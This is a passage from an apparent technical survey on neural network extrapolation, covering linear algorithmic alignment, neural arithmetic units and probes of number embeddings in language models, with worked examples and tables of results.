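Mitchell and colleagues also considered how each solution would work on other problems. Swapping the codes fails if more than one digit is constant, and so does the orthogonal matrix. Convolution works for numbers of any length and can learn to multiply by powers of two, which shifts the binary digits to the left. Converting the digits works for numbers of any size and for any linear function. They consider this conversion probably the only practical solution, although it avoids the original difficulty, because 7 lies between 6 and 8 on a number line and the odd numbers now fall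 within the range of the even ones.

The even numbers alone don't determine the right answer, since "copy four digits and write 0" fits them just as well as "copy all five". Each solution succeeds because the researchers added an assumption about the task.

### Leaving only a linear step to learn

Xu and colleagues propose a general remedy called *linear algorithmic alignment*. If the architecture or the input encoding already contains the non-linear steps of a task, the trainable parts only have to learn linear functions, which they can extrapolate.

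The example of y = t² becomes linear if both t and y are given as logarithms, because log y = 2 log t. The table compares a network that continues at its edge slope of 20 with one that works on logarithms and continues at a slope of 2 or, with a small error, 1.98:

| t | True value | Ordinary numbers | Logarithms, slope 2 | Logarithms, slope 1.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400 | 300 | 400 | 394 |
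| 100 | 10,000 | 1,900 | 10,000 | 9,550 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 19,900 | 1,000,000 | 912,000 |

The small error in the slope causes larger prediction errors farther from the training range, but the predictions remain far better than those made from ordinary numbers. The theorem still requires training data with both positive and negative logarithms. Values of t from 0.1 to 10 meet this requirement because their base-10 logarithms run from −1 to 1, but values from 1 to 10 only have logarithms from 0 to 1. Logarithms also make z = xy linear, but they make sums harder.

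For a non-linear step in the architecture, Xu and colleagues use the example of shortest paths. Suppose that the road from A to B is 2 km long, the road from B to C is 3 km and the direct road from A to C is 7 km. The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds the shortest distance from A to each place by repeating the update

distance to u = minimum over neighbours v of (distance to v + length of the road from v to u).

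After one round, B is at 2 km and C at 7 km. In the second round, the route through B reduces the distance to C to 2 + 3 = 5 km.

*Graph neural networks* have a similar structure. They store an embedding for each point in a network and repeatedly update it using the embeddings of its neighbours. *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (Jegelka, 2022) explains that they can combine the neighbours' contributions by taking a sum, an average, a minimum or a maximum. When the task is to find shortest routes, a network that takes the minimum only has to learn to add a distance and a road length, which also works if all roads are a hundred times longer, whereas one that takes the sum would have to learn a non-linear function.

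Xu and colleagues tested both versions on graphs with new sizes, structures and road lengths. Networks that took the minimum extrapolated much better, but the choice mattered less inside the training range. Errors were also higher when the training graphs had very few or very many connections. They proved their hypothesis only for a simpler task, finding the largest number of connections at any point in a graph.

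In another experiment, the researchers changed the inputs instead. A network had to predict the motion of objects under gravity from their masses, positions and velocities, and it failed for masses and distances outside the training range. For each pair of objects, the researchers then supplied the other object's mass times the vector towards it, divided by the cube of the distance between them. This added no information, but the network now only had to learn a linear function, and it extrapolated better.

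All three examples require someone who already knows which non-linear step the task needs. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the remedy often takes domain knowledge or an extensive search for a suitable model.

### Networks with built-in multiplication

A compromise is to give the network units that can multiply and let training decide which inputs to use. Xu and colleagues cite two designs of this kind, by Trask and colleagues (2018) and by Madsen and Johansen (2020), as examples of putting logarithms and exponentials into the architecture. In its simplest form, such a *neural arithmetic unit* computes

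exp(w₁ log x + w₂ log y) = x^w₁ × y^w₂.

The unit multiplies x and y when its weights are 1 and 1, divides x by y when they are 1 and −1, and squares x when they are 2 and 0. If training finds these weights exactly, the unit is correct for positive numbers of any size. If both weights are 0.99 instead of 1, the result is 4.5% too low when the true product is 100 (95.5 instead of 100) and 13% too low when it is a million.

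The formula also suggests why such units can be hard to train. The logarithm is undefined for zero and negative numbers and changes very quickly near zero. If x is 0.001 and its weight reaches −1 during training, x multiplies the unit's output by 1,000. A single input can then dominate the error and cause a large, unhelpful change in the weights.

Experiments with other built-in functions show that training doesn't always find the right solution. Xu and colleagues replaced ReLU with units that square their weighted sums. Two-layer networks with these units extrapolated quadratic functions well, but four-layer networks did not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers. For example, adding 10⁻⁸t⁸ to t² changes the value by only 1% at t = 10, but at t = 100 the added term is 100 million, while t² is 10,000. The researchers tested cosine units with only one or two inputs because they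 were so hard to train with many. Networks with tanh units, which level off like sigmoid units, extrapolated the tanh function only if the training range was wide enough.

A network can also multiply hidden vectors component by component. The survey *Hadamard product in deep learning* (2025) describes *polynomial networks* that work this way. According to the survey, a theorem shows that these networks, with ReLU units or no activation function, can extrapolate to non-linear functions when trained under conditions like those in Xu and colleagues' proofs.

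### Number embeddings beyond their range

Most of these experiments give the network numbers as plain quantities, but a language model receives them as embeddings. Xu and colleagues suggest that pretrained embeddings may already contain useful non-linear steps. A probe trained on smaller numbers could extrapolate to 1,500 only if the embedding of 1,500 lay where the pattern among the smaller numbers predicts.

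Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, tested this on the embeddings of their time. They trained small ReLU networks as probes on 80% of the whole numbers in a range and tested them on the other 20%. One probe had to recover a number from its embedding, and another had to predict the sum of two numbers from theirs. The table gives the typical error (the root mean square error):

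| Embedding | Value, 0–99 | Value, 0–999 | Value, 0–9,999 | Sum, 0–99 | Sum, 0–999 | Sum, 0–9,999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 29.9 | 293 | 2,883 | 42.0 | 410 | 4,389 |
| word2vec | 2.3 | 18.8 | 333 | 0.8 | 21.2 | 210 |
| GloVe | 2.2 | 13.8 | 174 | 0.8 | 16.5 | 180 |
| BERT | 3.2 | 29.0 | 432 | 4.6 | 67.8 | 455 |
| Network reading digits | 2.5 | 4.9 | 11.6 | 1.2 | 7.8 | 15.1 |

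With random vectors, the probe could do little better than guess the average every time. The pretrained embeddings were far more informative, although the probes rarely gave exact answers for larger ranges. The most accurate method was a convolutional network that read each number digit by digit and learned its embeddings together with the probe.

The researchers then trained probes on numbers from −500 to 500 and tested them on numbers from −2,000 to 2,000. The probes failed outside the training range for all six types of embedding, but in different ways. With word2vec, the predictions fell almost steadily as the numbers rose, while with BERT they mostly stayed near the highest training value.

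This experiment doesn't show whether the failures came from the embeddings or the probes. The embeddings of larger numbers may not continue the pattern of the smaller ones, or they may differ from the smaller ones in directions that the probes' training data didn't cover. Wallace and colleagues note that Trask and colleagues had attributed similar failures to the networks themselves.

Picking the largest of five numbers was sometimes easier. After training on numbers up to 150, probes scored as follows on lists of larger numbers, where guessing would give 20%:

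| Embedding | 151–160 | 151–180 | 151–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 19% | 17% | 21% |
| BERT | 35% | 11% | 14% |
| Convolutional network reading digits | 81% | 75% | 73% |
| LSTM reading digits | 88% | 84% | 82% |

Representing numbers as digits probably helps because most new values are then new combinations of familiar digits. A network trained on numbers up to 150 has not seen 187, but it has seen a 1 in the hundreds place, an 8 in the tens place and a 7 in the units place.

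The same weakness affected a complete question-answering system. Wallace and colleagues changed the numbers in the passages it read and asked it for the largest, the longest and so on. Its score fell from 67.7 to 64.1 when they increased each number by up to 20, and to 32.0 when they multiplied each number by 11 to 100. Training on passages with altered numbers could double the score on large numbers, because it brought more of those numbers into the training range.

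Tests on newer language models have given much better results, but the held-out numbers in these tests were inside the training range. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, studied models that have a separate token for every number from 0 to 999. Their probe compares an embedding with a code of sines and cosines for each of the thousand numbers and picks the best match. It identified held-out numbers almost perfectly in nearly every model and did better than probes based on a linear or logarithmic number line. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings show little of this wave pattern.

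Circles could in principle also help with numbers outside the training range. Suppose a probe is fitted to the numbers from 0 to 499, which cover half of a circle of period 1,000. Half a circle is enough to determine a linear map on the whole plane, so the map would also be right for 500 to 999. On a circle of period 10, the larger numbers would fall on the same points as numbers used to fit the probe. This works only if the model places larger numbers on the same circles, which can't be tested with held-out numbers scattered within the training range.

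The probe misread four numbers in Llama 3 1B: 0, 4, 977 and 999. Because 0 and 999 are the ends of the range, the probe must extrapolate slightly when they are held out, but four errors are too few to establish a pattern. When Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted these four embeddings to fit the waves, the model's error rate on sums involving them fell from 17.6% to 13.0%.

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* extends this work to numbers in ordinary text. Its probes identified held-out numbers with over 90% accuracy in most cases. Probes trained on ordinary text also worked on equations, but those trained on equations did not work well on text. The study also covers numbers between 10³ and 10¹⁸, which these models split into several tokens. The probes predict each token's value, which is still between 0 and 999, so this doesn't test values outside that range either.

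A probe can fail on numbers written in a notation it wasn't trained on. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) trained linear probes to read the logarithm of a number from Mistral-7B's hidden states. A probe trained on both ordinary decimals and scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10², reached an R² above 0.998 on held-out numbers. One trained only on decimals reached 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation reached 0.34 on decimals.
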